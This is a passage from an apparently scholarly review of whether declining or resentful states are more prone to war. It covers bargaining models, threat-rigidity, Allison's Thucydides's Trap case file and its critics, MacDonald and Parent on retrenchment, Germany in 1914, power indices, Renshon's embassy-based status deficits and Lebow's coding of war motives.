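Fearon's $100 example shows how that could affect a bargain. Suppose one player minds every dollar its rival gets as much as losing 50 cents of its own. The smallest share it will accept rises from $30 to about $43. A deal is still possible, because the rival would give up as much as $70 to avoid a war. But a rival that doesn't know about the grudge might offer $35, expecting that to be enough, and end up at war. If each player minds a dollar for its rival as much as losing a dollar of its own, only an even split will satisfy both, and if both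 are more resentful than that, no split will.

This treats resentment as a wish for the rival to have less, which the rival can satisfy by handing over money. Some people may instead want to do the harm themselves. If the resentful player would get satisfaction worth more than $40 from fighting, no division of the $100 can prevent a fight. Ecuador's 1995 war with Peru involved some resentment of this second kind, since feeling that they had avenged their 1941 defeat probably made it easier for Ecuadorians to compromise.

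Resentment can also change how a leader interprets the rival's actions. Suppose a leader thinks a rival is 60% likely to be hostile, and the rival then pulls its troops back from the border. If friendly rivals would do that 80% of the time and hostile ones 20% of the time, the leader's estimate should fall to about 27%. A resentful leader may decide that a hostile rival would be just as likely as a friendly one to withdraw, as a trick, in which case the estimate stays at 60% and the concession has not reassured the leader at all. A leader whose rival has faked a withdrawal before might reach the same conclusion without any resentment.

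Humiliation makes revenge and the pursuit of status hard to tell apart. Barnhart (2013), in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, argues that states will sacrifice more for prestige after a public humiliation, and unlike Renshon, she treats anger as part of the cause. A humiliated state's choice of target is better evidence of its motive than its anger is, at least when the state is strong enough to have a choice. For example, seizing a colony on another continent might restore its prestige but would not be revenge.

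### Organizations that freeze

Research on organizations gives a reason to expect the opposite reaction to loss. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that when an organization's vital interests are threatened, its members take in less information through fewer channels, and control moves to a smaller group at the top. Both changes push the organization back towards what it already knows how to do. In the company example, the managers would cut costs, demand more reports and go on selling the same product, rather than sign the deal or start a price war.

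Staw and colleagues based this argument on earlier research, without collecting new data, but later writers have described similar behaviour. Amabile and Conti (1999), summarizing earlier work, describe declining organizations as resistant to change and prone to rigid behaviour. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, studied Nokia between 2005 and 2010, when it lost its dominance in mobile phones. They conclude that fear shared among its top and middle managers damaged its smartphone development. This fear seems to have led to a slow failure rather than a reckless attack on a rival.

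Rigid behaviour isn't necessarily safe, though. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* notes that habitual responses sometimes work but often fail when the threat is large and new. The habit itself can also be dangerous. If an army has always answered a crisis by mobilizing, officers who fall back on routine will mobilize, and the other side will see an escalation. So the thesis predicts fewer new kinds of risk, but not necessarily less risk overall.

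It is also unclear when to expect rigidity and when to expect a gamble. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that scholars have used the threat-rigidity thesis widely but often without keeping to its assumptions. They ask for clearer work on which threats produce rigidity. Until researchers can predict this, they can explain either response to decline after the fact, citing prospect theory if the firm gambled and threat-rigidity if it froze. Studies of firms that miss their performance targets give some idea of which response is more common.

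The two reactions can occur together. If a threat concentrates control in a few people at the top, it also excludes from the decision some of those who might have objected to a gamble. Staff may follow routine more closely while the chief executive risks the whole company.

### How feelings become policy

All of these mechanisms except threat-rigidity start with what particular people think or feel, which then has to become the policy of a state or firm. Renshon avoids having to explain this step by assuming that leaders' concerns about status mirror those of the state. Levy and colleagues think this assumption misses something. Powers points out that Renshon's own cases include many leaders preoccupied with their personal prestige, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II and Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis. If status matters mainly when such leaders are in charge, two states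 with the same status deficit could behave quite differently.

A leader's resentment becomes policy only if officials come up with an option that would hurt the rival and a cabinet or board allows it. These steps probably keep a lot of resentment from affecting policy. A finance director with no grudge can ask what a price war is for, and a general can say that an attack will fail. Such objections are less likely if the leader appoints the people who are supposed to raise them, or if those people share the resentment.

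The feelings of voters or employees can also influence leaders who don't share them. A leader with no ill will towards the rival may still refuse a sensible compromise because angry voters would punish it, and a new chief executive may inherit engineers who have spent ten years trying to beat one competitor. Vuori and Huy's study of Nokia suggests that emotions shared among managers can shape what a large firm does without anyone at the top deciding that they should. But the emotion in that study was fear, which people can pick up from their own situation. People who weren't there for an old injury have to learn to resent it, through schoolbooks and commemorations in a country or colleagues' stories in a firm.

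A change of leadership can help show who holds the resentment. If the hostility stops when a leader leaves office, the resentment was probably the leader's own. If it continues under a successor who has no history with the rival, the public or the staff more likely share the resentment, unless the original dispute continues and would make any two leaders hostile to each other.

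## Whether declining states start wars

The best-known evidence that shifts in power are dangerous comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian's remark that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies his 2017 book *Destined for War*, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war.

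Twelve of the file's sixteen cases (75%) ended in war, but the file can't show that decline made war more likely because it includes no great powers in steady positions for comparison. It also counts any war between the two powers, whoever started it, whereas the claim is that declining states are more likely to escalate.

### How a rivalry gets into Allison's file

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers began with well-known histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and listed every contest they found between a major rising power and a major ruling one. They compared these with leading accounts of each case, and where historians disagreed they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They argue that the usual concerns about selection bias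 do not apply, since they looked for every case since 1500 rather than a sample.

Counting the cases in standard histories would give the right rate of war if historians wrote about peaceful shifts in power as readily as violent ones, which seems unlikely. Suppose there were 30 shifts and 12 led to war, a rate of 40%. If the histories discuss all 12 wars but only 4 of the 18 peaceful shifts, a researcher who collects every case in them will find war in 12 out of 16, or 75%.

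Hanania (2021) makes a related objection in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*. Allison's case file includes a case only if one state *threatened* to displace another, which depends partly on what the two governments wanted, so it leaves out countries that grow quickly without challenging anyone. Hanania compares this to counting how often the most aggressive people in a bar fight, then drawing conclusions about any two strong people. He also objects that the researchers don't define "rise", "rule" or "rapid". They include Germany's overtaking of Britain and France since the 1990s but leave out the American takeover of France's role in Indochina, although both cases involved allies.

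The choice of cases greatly affects the result. Allison's project was considering 14 more cases, 7 of which ended in war, and Hanania points out that adding them would give 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, there would be about a 4% chance of 12 or more wars in 16 cases, and about a 10% chance of 19 or more in 30. So the larger set would not pass the usual 5% test for showing that war is more likely than peace.

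In an appendix to his book, Allison agrees that his cases are too few to support laws or to be of use to statisticians, and says his purpose is to explore a phenomenon. But Hanania quotes him writing in the *Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not" between the United States and China, which is a statistical claim. Hanania adds that sixteen cases could be informative if the researchers had chosen them well, which seems right. Allison's reply justifies studying the cases as histories, but it doesn't support the 75% figure.

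Graduate students and faculty at NYU have since replicated the study with the same question, variables and literature, in a version last updated in September 2025. They found 21 cases where Allison's team had found 16, which suggests that the criteria leave a lot to judgment. After they dropped three cases they considered dynastic or religious, 12 of the remaining 18 had ended in war, or 66.7%. Dropping the two such cases from Allison's list leaves 10 wars in 14, or 71.4%. The rates are close, but both teams used the same books, so anything missing from those books is missing from both studies.

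Neither team found any wars in what NYU calls the "post-Westphalian" period, the era of the rules-based international order. That is weak evidence of change because the period has only two cases. Even if the chance of war in each were still two thirds, both would stay peaceful one time in nine. Hanania's count is stronger evidence, with one war in seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century, including the project's candidates. If each case had a 75% chance of war, there would be one war or none only about once in 750 tries. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, though Hanania also mentions greater wealth, satellite imagery and faster communication between leaders.

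### Which side attacks

The histories in the file describe wars that started in different ways. In 1519 Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor, and Francis I of France, who feared encirclement, pushed his allies to invade Charles's lands, which fits the preventive motive. But rising states also started wars. The Ottoman Empire invaded Hungary in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529, and Sweden landed troops in Germany in 1630. Sweden's king, Gustavus Adolphus, acted out of fear even though his country was rising, telling his nobles that the Hapsburgs were coming closer and that it was better to fight on enemy ground.

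Levy discussed which side attacks when he reviewed Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?* alongside DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*. The older power transition theory expects the rising state to start the war if it is dissatisfied with the international order. The theory's founder, A. F. K. Organski, admitted that attacking while still weaker would be foolish, since the rising state only has to wait. Levy treats an attack by the rising state and a preventive attack by the declining one as separate routes to war. He says scholars have paid far too little attention to who starts wars during power transitions, and when.

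Chan argues that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, because great powers have fought wars without a transition and have gone through transitions peacefully. Levy accepts this but adds that it doesn't settle how much transitions matter. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer but causes many cases of it. Chan also suggests that emotions such as envy, resentment and desperation might connect shifts in power to war. Levy finds this plausible. If it is true, counts of wars during transitions mix the effects of decline with those of resentment.

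Some of the file's peaceful cases suggest that weakness can keep a declining state from starting a preventive war. In the 1490s Spain suddenly became Portugal's rival for overseas empire, and the Portuguese king believed that Columbus's islands belonged to him. The two countries nevertheless agreed in 1494 to divide the new lands between them. Portugal could not afford another war with Spain, Spain had just finished an expensive war, and both kings feared that the pope would excommunicate them. Similarly, in the simple two-year bargaining model, a declining state fights only if it still has a good chance of winning.

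### What great powers do after losing a place

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, first identify cases of decline and then examine what happened next, which is a better design for testing the claim. They rank the great powers by share of economic output and define "acute relative decline" as losing a place in this ranking for at least five years. They find eighteen cases since 1870.

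The most common response was retrenchment, which means cutting foreign commitments to fit reduced means. The authors' policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen states retrenched. War broke out close to the change of rank in between one and four cases, or 6% to 22%. Declining states also armed more slowly than other great powers:

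| Change over five years | Declining great powers | Other great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% |
| Military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% |

The states that fell furthest signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and markedly less likely to escalate one to a high level. Parent has since made a stronger claim, calling decline "one of the biggest causes of peace" in the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*.

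The pair's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, counts sixteen cases instead. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, notes the difference but doesn't explain it. It could easily come from the data. The number of cases depends on which states count as great powers and on estimates of what they produced more than a century ago. If one power had 10.0% of the total and another 9.8%, a small correction to either figure could add or remove a change of rank. The later count covers nine powers and relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures. A difference of two cases doesn't affect the general picture, but it would matter to anyone who relied on the exact percentages.

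According to *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (马, 2020), a Chinese review, the book measures the depth of decline by the fall in a state's share of great-power output in the five years after it loses its place. A fall of less than two percentage points is shallow, two to four is moderate, and more than four is deep. States in shallow decline should mostly make changes at home, while those in deep decline should also give up commitments abroad. The sixteen cases largely fit this pattern. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) quotes the book as saying only two of the declining powers stuck to the status quo. But 马 notes that Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987 were highly belligerent, although neither launched a preventive war.

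These results count against the simple form of the decline claim, but they are weaker evidence against the preventive motive. MacDonald and Parent include a state only once a rival has overtaken it, whereas a state with a preventive motive should attack earlier, while it is still ahead. If it attacks and wins, the rival may never overtake it, in which case it would never enter their data. Their finding that states behave cautiously after being overtaken is compatible with states being dangerous shortly before.

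The number of independent cases is also unclear. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) reports that Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases and Germany the rising power in eight. The pattern may reflect British foreign policy more than decline. The article also argues that losing first place is different from slipping from third to fifth, because only the leading state sets the rules. That difference could matter a lot for the United States and China, but the book has few cases of a leading state losing first place.

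MacDonald and Parent expect some states to find retrenchment harder than others. According to 马, they think a leading power is more likely to hide its decline and delay retrenchment. Retrenchment is easier for a state that has capable allies, can leave one region without weakening its position in others, and does not fear invasion. Britain before 1914 met these conditions fairly well. But 马 complains that MacDonald and Parent focus mostly on which kind of retrenchment states choose, and never properly explain why states choose it over war.

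The policy brief also reports that six of the fifteen retrenching states recovered their former rank, while no state that failed to retrench did. If fifteen of the eighteen retrenched, the second group has only three members. Even if each of those three had the same 40% chance of recovery, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none recovered. Retrenchment may well help states recover their rank, but this comparison is too small to show it.

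### Declining democracies

Britain's large share of the cases makes it hard to judge another well-known finding. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Schweller argues that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, but no democracy has ever started one. He says democracies that face a rising challenger accommodate it, form defensive alliances or build up their own forces, depending on whether the challenger is also a democracy.

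He accepts that authoritarian states don't always attack. France under Napoleon III, for example, stood aside in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria. He also limits his claim to strong opponents, because he thinks public opinion and democratic institutions do less to stop a preventive war against a weak one. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that democracies don't fight preventive wars, but not to his narrower one about declining leaders and rising challengers.

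MacDonald and Parent found that democracies and other states were about equally likely to retrench. This suggests that restraint in decline is not unique to democracies, though it doesn't directly contradict Schweller, since two kinds of government could retrench equally often and still differ in how often they go to war. The absence of preventive wars in a short list of declining democracies could also be due to chance. If declining great powers of every kind started preventive wars 10% of the time, there would be a 43% chance of seeing none in eight democratic declines.

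Zelikow mentions that Americans debated preventive war between 1949 and 1954, the years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Their decision against it fits Schweller's argument, but it also fits the view that such a war would have been too damaging.

### What German leaders expected in 1914

MacDonald and Parent leave Germany in 1914 out of their cases because its share of output had not fallen in the way they require. Zelikow considers this a serious omission, since German leaders were deeply worried about decline.

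They worried mainly about Russia. After losing a war to Japan and going through a revolution in 1904–05, Russia stepped back from its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. By 1912, its rapid economic recovery had astonished the rest of Europe. That year Russia began a military build-up, the "Big Program", which was due to finish in 1917.

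On 7 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, discussed the situation with an aide, Kurt Riezler. A Bosnian Serb had shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne nine days earlier, and Bethmann had just promised to back Austria-Hungary in whatever strong measures it took. Riezler wrote in his diary, which Zelikow quotes, that Russia's military power was "growing rapidly", that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic build-up in Poland, and that Austria was getting weaker and less able to act.

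Tests of the decline claim need this kind of evidence, a private record of what a leader expected, made at the time of the decision. This record also shows that the shift he saw was not in the size of the German economy. Levy adds that Germany's plan for a two-front war depended on defeating France before Russia could use its full strength, and a faster and stronger Russian army would ruin that plan. Comparing only Germany and Russia would therefore understate the problem.

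But a leader can expect decline without acting because of it. At least four explanations are compatible with the diary:

- Germany wanted a war before 1917. In that case its leaders should have been disappointed if Russia had backed down.
- Germany wanted a diplomatic victory and was willing to risk war for it. Russia had given way in a series of Balkan crises between 1908 and 1913, so its leaders had some reason to expect the same again. If they were wrong, at least the war would come early.
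- Germany wanted to save its only strong ally. Then the decline that mattered was Austria-Hungary's, and Germany might have acted in much the same way if the Russian army had stood still.
- Russia had become less willing to give way. Zelikow thinks that its leaders, after so many retreats and such a successful recovery, felt that they could now be tough. On this account the rising side did a good deal to turn a crisis into a war.

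Zelikow himself says that Bethmann was not planning a preventive war and was trying, "not very thoughtfully", to support an ally. The first explanation therefore looks doubtful for Bethmann, though less so for Moltke, who in 1912 had already wanted war soon. The second and third are hard to separate, since Riezler's note mentions Russian strength and Austrian weakness together, and each made the other worse. Fear of decline may have made Germany more willing to take the risk, but it is much less clear that Germany would have stayed out of the crisis without it.

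Scholars disagree about whether Germany was the rising power in the First World War. Allison treats the war as a struggle between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain. Levy criticizes this view because their naval race was basically over by 1911–12 and Germany saw Russia as its main threat. In Levy's account Germany feared decline, so the same war could count as evidence for either theory. Under MacDonald and Parent's conditions, Germany was also badly placed to retrench, because its main ally was weakening and it feared attack from both sides.

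### Estimating what leaders expected

Researchers can't study leaders' diaries for every pair of states over two centuries, so statistical work needs another measure of what leaders expected. Later changes in each side's power can be misleading, because a preventive war can prevent the shift that leaders feared. Suppose a state's leaders believe that a neighbour with a 30% chance of beating them today will have a 60% chance in five years. They attack and win, and the neighbour's chance falls to 10%. In the data, the war looks like an attack on a declining rival.

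Past growth is another possible substitute, but it doesn't capture shifts that happen in steps. For example, projecting Russia's past growth forward would not have singled out 1917, the year its programme was due to finish.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson build a statistical model that forecasts states' future power, and use its forecasts to estimate how likely each state in a pair is to win a future war against the other. They find that when one state's expected future chance of winning increases, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

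This is probably the best statistical support for the decline claim, because Bell and Johnson measure expected shifts and look at which state attacks. Still, an expected shift can raise the risk of war enough to matter to a government while leaving war very unlikely. Suppose two states have a 1-in-1,000 chance of war in any year, and an expected shift in power doubles it. The chance of at least one war in ten years rises from about 1% to about 2%.

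A model's forecast also differs from a leader's. It can't include false intelligence that leaders believed, such as the reports on Iraq's weapons in 2003. Where leaders were systematically wrong about the future, the model's forecast will be a poor measure of what they expected, even if it predicts power well.

Bell and Johnson find that expected decline leads to attacks, while MacDonald and Parent find that declining states avoid disputes. The two pairs study different moments, and a state may be more dangerous while it expects to fall behind and more careful once it has. The commitment problem would produce this pattern. But nobody has shown that this timing explains the difference, which could also come from the different ways the two pairs measure power.

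### What the indices of power measure

Most statistical studies of war measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War Project publishes. It combines six things:

- military spending
- military personnel
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- total population
- urban population

For each of these, the project works out a state's share of the world total in a given year. If the six shares are $s_1$ to $s_6$, the state's score is their average:

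$$\text{CINC} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5 + s_6}{6}$$

To compare two states, researchers usually take the capability ratio, $\text{CINC}_A / (\text{CINC}_A + \text{CINC}_B)$, which is above one half if A is stronger.

The index oddly gives every category equal weight. A state with 10% of the world total in every category has a score of 0.10. If it doubles its share of military spending to 20%, its score rises to about 0.117. Doubling its share of the world's city-dwellers instead would raise the score by the same amount, but few neighbours would find the two equally alarming. The index also leaves out training, technology, geography, allies and nuclear weapons, some of which worried German leaders in 1914.

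Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio predicts who wins militarized disputes barely better than random guessing. When they applied machine learning to the same underlying data, their predictions were about ten times as good. So the ratio's six components contain useful information about who will win, but averaging them and taking a ratio loses most of it. When they repeated eighteen earlier studies that had included the ratio as a control, their own measure usually fitted the data better.

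If a researcher measures decline by changes in the capability ratio and finds no connection with war, decline may not make war more likely, or the ratio may measure military strength too poorly to reveal a real connection. Studies that use the ratio to hold power constant, including some on rivalry and status, have a similar weakness, because they may not compare states of similar strength.

GDP avoids the arbitrary weights, and historians have estimates of it for most great powers since about 1870. But it can make a large, poor country look stronger than it is. A state with 100 million people who each produce $1,000 a year has a larger economy than one with 20 million who each produce $4,000, at $100 billion to $80 billion. The poorer state, however, has to feed and govern five times as many people before it can pay for an army. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore multiplies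 GDP by GDP per person, which here puts the richer state ahead by more than three to one. Researchers using the two measures would disagree about which state was stronger, and could also disagree about which was in decline.

MacDonald and Parent's measure also gives odd results, recording no decline at all for China or the United States. Against this, Zelikow points to the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when tens of millions of Chinese starved, and to American worries in the 1970s. Critics raised the problem soon after the 2011 article, in *Correspondence* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). Zelikow reports that MacDonald and Parent have always answered that GDP is objective and that no alternative works across all periods and countries.

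Their answer is partly convincing, because a researcher who can choose a new measure for each country can make almost anything look like decline. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. If leaders act on what they believe about their position, GDP is useful only as far as it tracks those beliefs. Schweller concedes something similar in a footnote, where he writes about actual shifts in power but says that the perception of a shift is what motivates a preventive war.

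### Declines and wars that leave no trace

Zelikow would prefer an openly subjective set of cases, chosen by searching each great power's history for times when its leaders had a major debate about decline and what to do about it. He expects this would roughly triple the number of cases and still support MacDonald and Parent, but he hasn't tried it.

Decline might make a state more aggressive or more conciliatory, and China under Mao responded in both ways to two crises within about ten years. During the Great Leap Forward, it broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution had weakened it again, it sought a rapprochement with the United States. Zelikow also suspects that success is often more dangerous than decline. His examples include Russia after its recovery and the United States, which invaded Iraq after finding the first stage of the war in Afghanistan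 surprisingly easy.

A set based on leaders' debates would also include some cases in which leaders considered preventive war but did not start one. Americans debated such a war against the Soviet Union in 1949–54, but most datasets record only that the two countries did not fight. A researcher might conclude from this that the preventive motive was absent, although it was strong enough for people to argue over. The United States may have held back because of the expected losses, moral objections or a belief that time was on its side.

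Even this approach would miss cases in which a government held back from arming because it feared a preventive strike, since the historical record would show only two states at peace with a stable balance between them. If such restraint is common, the shifts we can observe are disproportionately the ones that rivals were unable or unwilling to stop, and the frequency of preventive war among them will understate how often governments feared it.

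## Whether status deficits and past disputes make states more aggressive

Leaders can feel that other governments undervalue their state, or stay bitter about an old defeat, even while the state's power holds steady. Measures of power don't capture either feeling, so researchers have looked for signs of them elsewhere, mainly in records of embassies, historians' accounts of why wars began, and lists of past disputes between the same two states.

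### Building a status deficit out of embassies

According to the theory of status deficits, leaders who think other governments rank their state too low may use force to change those governments' minds. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, tests this statistically. He can't observe what rank leaders think they deserve, so he infers it from their state's material capability. Renshon's *Introduction* (2017) to his book *Fighting for Status* describes the method, which goes roughly like this:

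1. He starts from records of which states send diplomats to which. Earlier researchers counted the diplomats that each state received. Renshon also gives more weight to those who come from high-ranking states.
2. He sorts states into groups of peers. One way is to group them by region. Another is "community detection", in which an algorithm looks for clusters of states with many ties to each other, mainly diplomatic, trade and alliance ties.
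3. He treats a state's capability as a guide to the standing its leaders expect.
4. The deficit is the amount by which the state's diplomatic standing falls short of that expectation.

Weighting embassies by the status of the countries that send them can change a state's status score a lot. Suppose two states each host three embassies. The first state's embassies come from countries that host 60, 50 and 40 embassies, and the second's come from countries that host 8, 5 and 2. A plain count gives the two states equal scores. Weighting each embassy by the number its sender hosts gives the first state 150 and the second 15. The senders' scores then need the same weighting, so a computer repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

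The choice of peers matters too. In a simplified version that uses ranks, the same state could look satisfied or frustrated:

| Comparison group | Capability rank | Diplomatic rank | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 40th | 38th | None |
| Five states in its region | 2nd | 4th | 2 places |

Renshon finds that states with larger status deficits are more likely to start militarized disputes and wars, and that deficits within the peer group matter most. The relationship is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is not necessarily large. *Fighting for Status* (Renshon 2012), the doctoral thesis behind this work, makes the stronger claim that under-recognized states are "overwhelmingly" more likely to start disputes, at almost every level of intensity. Wars are rare, however, so most states with a deficit do not start one in any given year.

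### Whether the deficit is only power under another name

A deficit is one quantity minus another, which makes it hard to interpret. Let $P$ be a state's power and $S$ its diplomatic standing, both measured on the same scale with the same spread, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Now suppose status has no effect at all and disputes depend only on power, rising by $c$ for each unit of it. A researcher who relates disputes to the deficit $P - S$ alone will still find an effect, of size

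$$c \times \frac{1 - r}{2 - 2r} = \frac{c}{2}$$

Without a control for power, half of its effect on aggression would look like an effect of status deficits, however strongly power and standing are correlated (unless the correlation is perfect). Controlling for power prevents this only to the extent that power is measured well, and the usual measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, barely predicts who wins disputes.

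Statistical evidence can also mislead when the measure is sound but the model assumes the wrong shape for a relationship. Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, found that this error produced the apparent gain in diplomatic rank from starting a conflict. Researchers had assumed a straight-line relationship between capability and changes in rank, but the true relationship is curved. Suppose weak, middling and strong states have capability scores of 0, 0.02 and 0.15, and gain 0, 4 and 4 places in rank over some period for reasons unrelated to war. A straight line from the weak to the strong states predicts that the middling ones will gain about half a place. If the middling states also start most of the disputes, the model will attribute the other three and a half places to the disputes.

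Ward's correction concerns what states get from fighting, so it doesn't refute Renshon's finding about which states start fights. But it weakens the case that force is a sensible way to gain status, and Renshon's theory needs that claim to hold if leaders are to learn from experience. Ward also thinks the correction affects how researchers should model the link between dissatisfaction and aggression.

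Renshon's findings about targets have a related problem. He reports that dissatisfied states pick weaker opponents of equal or higher rank, as his theory predicts. Robert Trager, a contributor to the roundtable by Levy and colleagues, wonders whether this follows from the definition of dissatisfaction. The five-state region in the table suggests that it could. The dissatisfied state is second in capability and fourth in diplomatic rank, so three of the other four states are weaker and three rank higher. If it chose its opponent at random, it would attack a weaker state 75% of the time and a higher-ranking one 75% of the time.

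The members of a peer group may not be competitors, because an algorithm that clusters states by their ties may be grouping friends together. *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* finds that states grouped by their votes and speeches at the United Nations have less conflict. Friends can compete for standing, but Renshon's theory predicts that a dissatisfied state will look for its target among its peers. *Challenges from Below* (2021) also reports that virtually all existing explanations of why rising powers become dissatisfied have them comparing themselves with the established powers, which may be in another group.

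The connection may not hold in every period either. Volgy and Mayhall (1995), in *Status inconsistency and international war*, split the years from 1950 to 1987 into two periods and conclude that mismatches between power and recognition are associated with war only under certain international conditions. Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status in the International Relations*, finds that these mismatches generally shrank between 1960 and 2015. A result averaged over two centuries may therefore depend heavily on years when the mismatches were larger.

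### Losing standing over time

A status deficit describes a state's position in a single year, while Choi, in a study in the *Journal of Peace Research*, examines whether its standing is getting worse. A state whose power and recognition fall together has no deficit at any point, although its leaders may mind the fall a great deal, and a state can be under-recognized for fifty years without its standing getting any worse.

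Choi's algorithm sorts the ties between states, so a state belongs to every community in which it has ties, whereas most algorithms put each state in only one. *Where you sit matters* (Choi, 2021) found eleven such communities in the 2005 diplomatic network, among them former Soviet states, West African countries and Taiwan's diplomatic partners. Only a few major powers belonged to several. "Relational status decline" is a fall in how well a state is embedded across different communities. A state declines in this sense if it loses its only two ties to a region, but hardly at all if it loses two embassies from a region where it has twenty others.

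Choi studies nearly 200 years of militarized disputes and finds that states in relational decline are significantly more likely to start them. This finding is closer to the decline claim than Renshon's, because it concerns a loss of position rather than a status deficit. But relational decline is a loss of recognition, which a state could suffer while its army and economy were growing.

Choi's earlier work makes the result harder to interpret. She found that from 1817 to 2001, "brokers", states that connect others with no direct tie to each other, were more likely to start disputes, and that the effect was nearly twice that of military capability. Her explanation is that a government at the centre of the network has information and connections that it can use as leverage against others. Both holding a good position in the network and losing one therefore seem to make states more aggressive.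 This could be the case if the most dangerous states are well connected ones that have begun to lose their position. But if embassies give a state leverage, gaining or losing them changes what the state can do as well as how its leaders feel.

The aggression that leads to a dispute can also lower a state's standing before the dispute begins. Suppose a government starts bullying its neighbour, three countries withdraw their ambassadors in protest, and the two armies clash months later. In the data, the loss of standing would come before the clash and seem to have caused it, even though the bullying caused both. Choi found that governments take cues from one another when they break off diplomatic ties, so a single quarrel could lose a state many embassies.

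### What an embassy count can't show

Embassies are still a reasonable measure of recognition. They are public, they cost money, and governments have exchanged them for two centuries, so researchers can compare states over periods that interviews and polls don't cover. Governments also care about embassies as symbols, as the competition between China and Taiwan for diplomatic partners shows.

But governments open embassies for many reasons. *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads* (2005) examined 36,290 pairs of states in 2000, counting A's ties to B separately from B's ties to A. Only 21% had any diplomatic tie. Trade and having a similar kind of government significantly predicted where states sent ambassadors, but military capability did not do so consistently. States also sent fewer ambassadors to countries in civil war, which could create a false link between status and aggression. A civil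 war drives out ambassadors, which enlarges the country's measured status deficit, and it may also spill over into a dispute with a neighbour, even if nobody in the government feels slighted.

A state can be admired and still have little diplomatic recognition. Many governments that admire Taiwan have no embassy there because China objects. Taiwan's embassy count would rightly suggest that it has less recognition than expected for its economy, but not that those governments think little of it.

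A status deficit is poor evidence that a state's leaders feel resentful, even if it predicts disputes well. Leaders may not know that their state hosts fewer embassies than its peers, or may know and not care. If they do care, the number of embassies doesn't show whom they blame.

Renshon has given two explanations for the link between status deficits and disputes. In his thesis, he identifies negative emotions as a key pathway, based on an experiment with political and military leaders. In his book, he treats "frustration" as a weak explanation and explains the link through strategy instead. His statistics fit both explanations. He wrote in 2017 that no earlier research had shown a causal effect of status on anything in international politics, which is a large part of why he ran experiments.

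Some dissatisfied states never fight. In *Boys and Their Toys*, Johnson and Shreve (2023) argue that status symbols make up a larger share of the weapons that under-recognized states import. In the roundtable by Levy and colleagues, Barry O'Neill gives the similar example of the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018. O'Neill thinks they don't change the strategic situation, since neither Russia nor the United States could stop the other's existing missiles anyway, and that their appeal is probably prestige. A study of disputes would count a government as peaceful if it responded to a slight only by spending on such weapons, even if it was still resentful.

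### Coding why wars began

Historians' accounts can be better evidence of motives than embassy counts, because historians read what leaders wrote. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow (2010) used historians' work to code the motives of the side that started each of 94 wars since 1648. Each war caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. He coded some wars as having more than one motive.

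| Motive | Times coded | Share of all 107 motives | Share of 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

The 58% is a share of motives, although scholars including Lebow and Renshon have described it as a share of wars. Renshon also doubts the figure, suggesting that even people who agree that status matters might be sceptical that it motivated so many wars.

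Lebow tried to bias his coding against his own theory. He counted a war as a security war if it was fought to preserve territory, independence or a regime, and he listed both security and standing as motives for the First World War, although he thinks standing came first. He also concedes that the figure for security is low partly because he coded only the side that started each war, and the side under attack is usually fighting for its safety.

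Even with these precautions, a motive is much harder to code than a date or a death toll. Lebow sometimes infers what a state wanted from what it did, which is risky when several motives would lead to the same act. For example, he sees anger and a concern for honour in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and thinks the motives of standing and revenge arguably combined. Debs and Monteiro explain the same invasion by doubts about a hidden weapons programme, without appealing to anger. These readings differ even though members of the government gave interviews and wrote memoirs, and the evidence for a war in 1672 is unlikely to be better.

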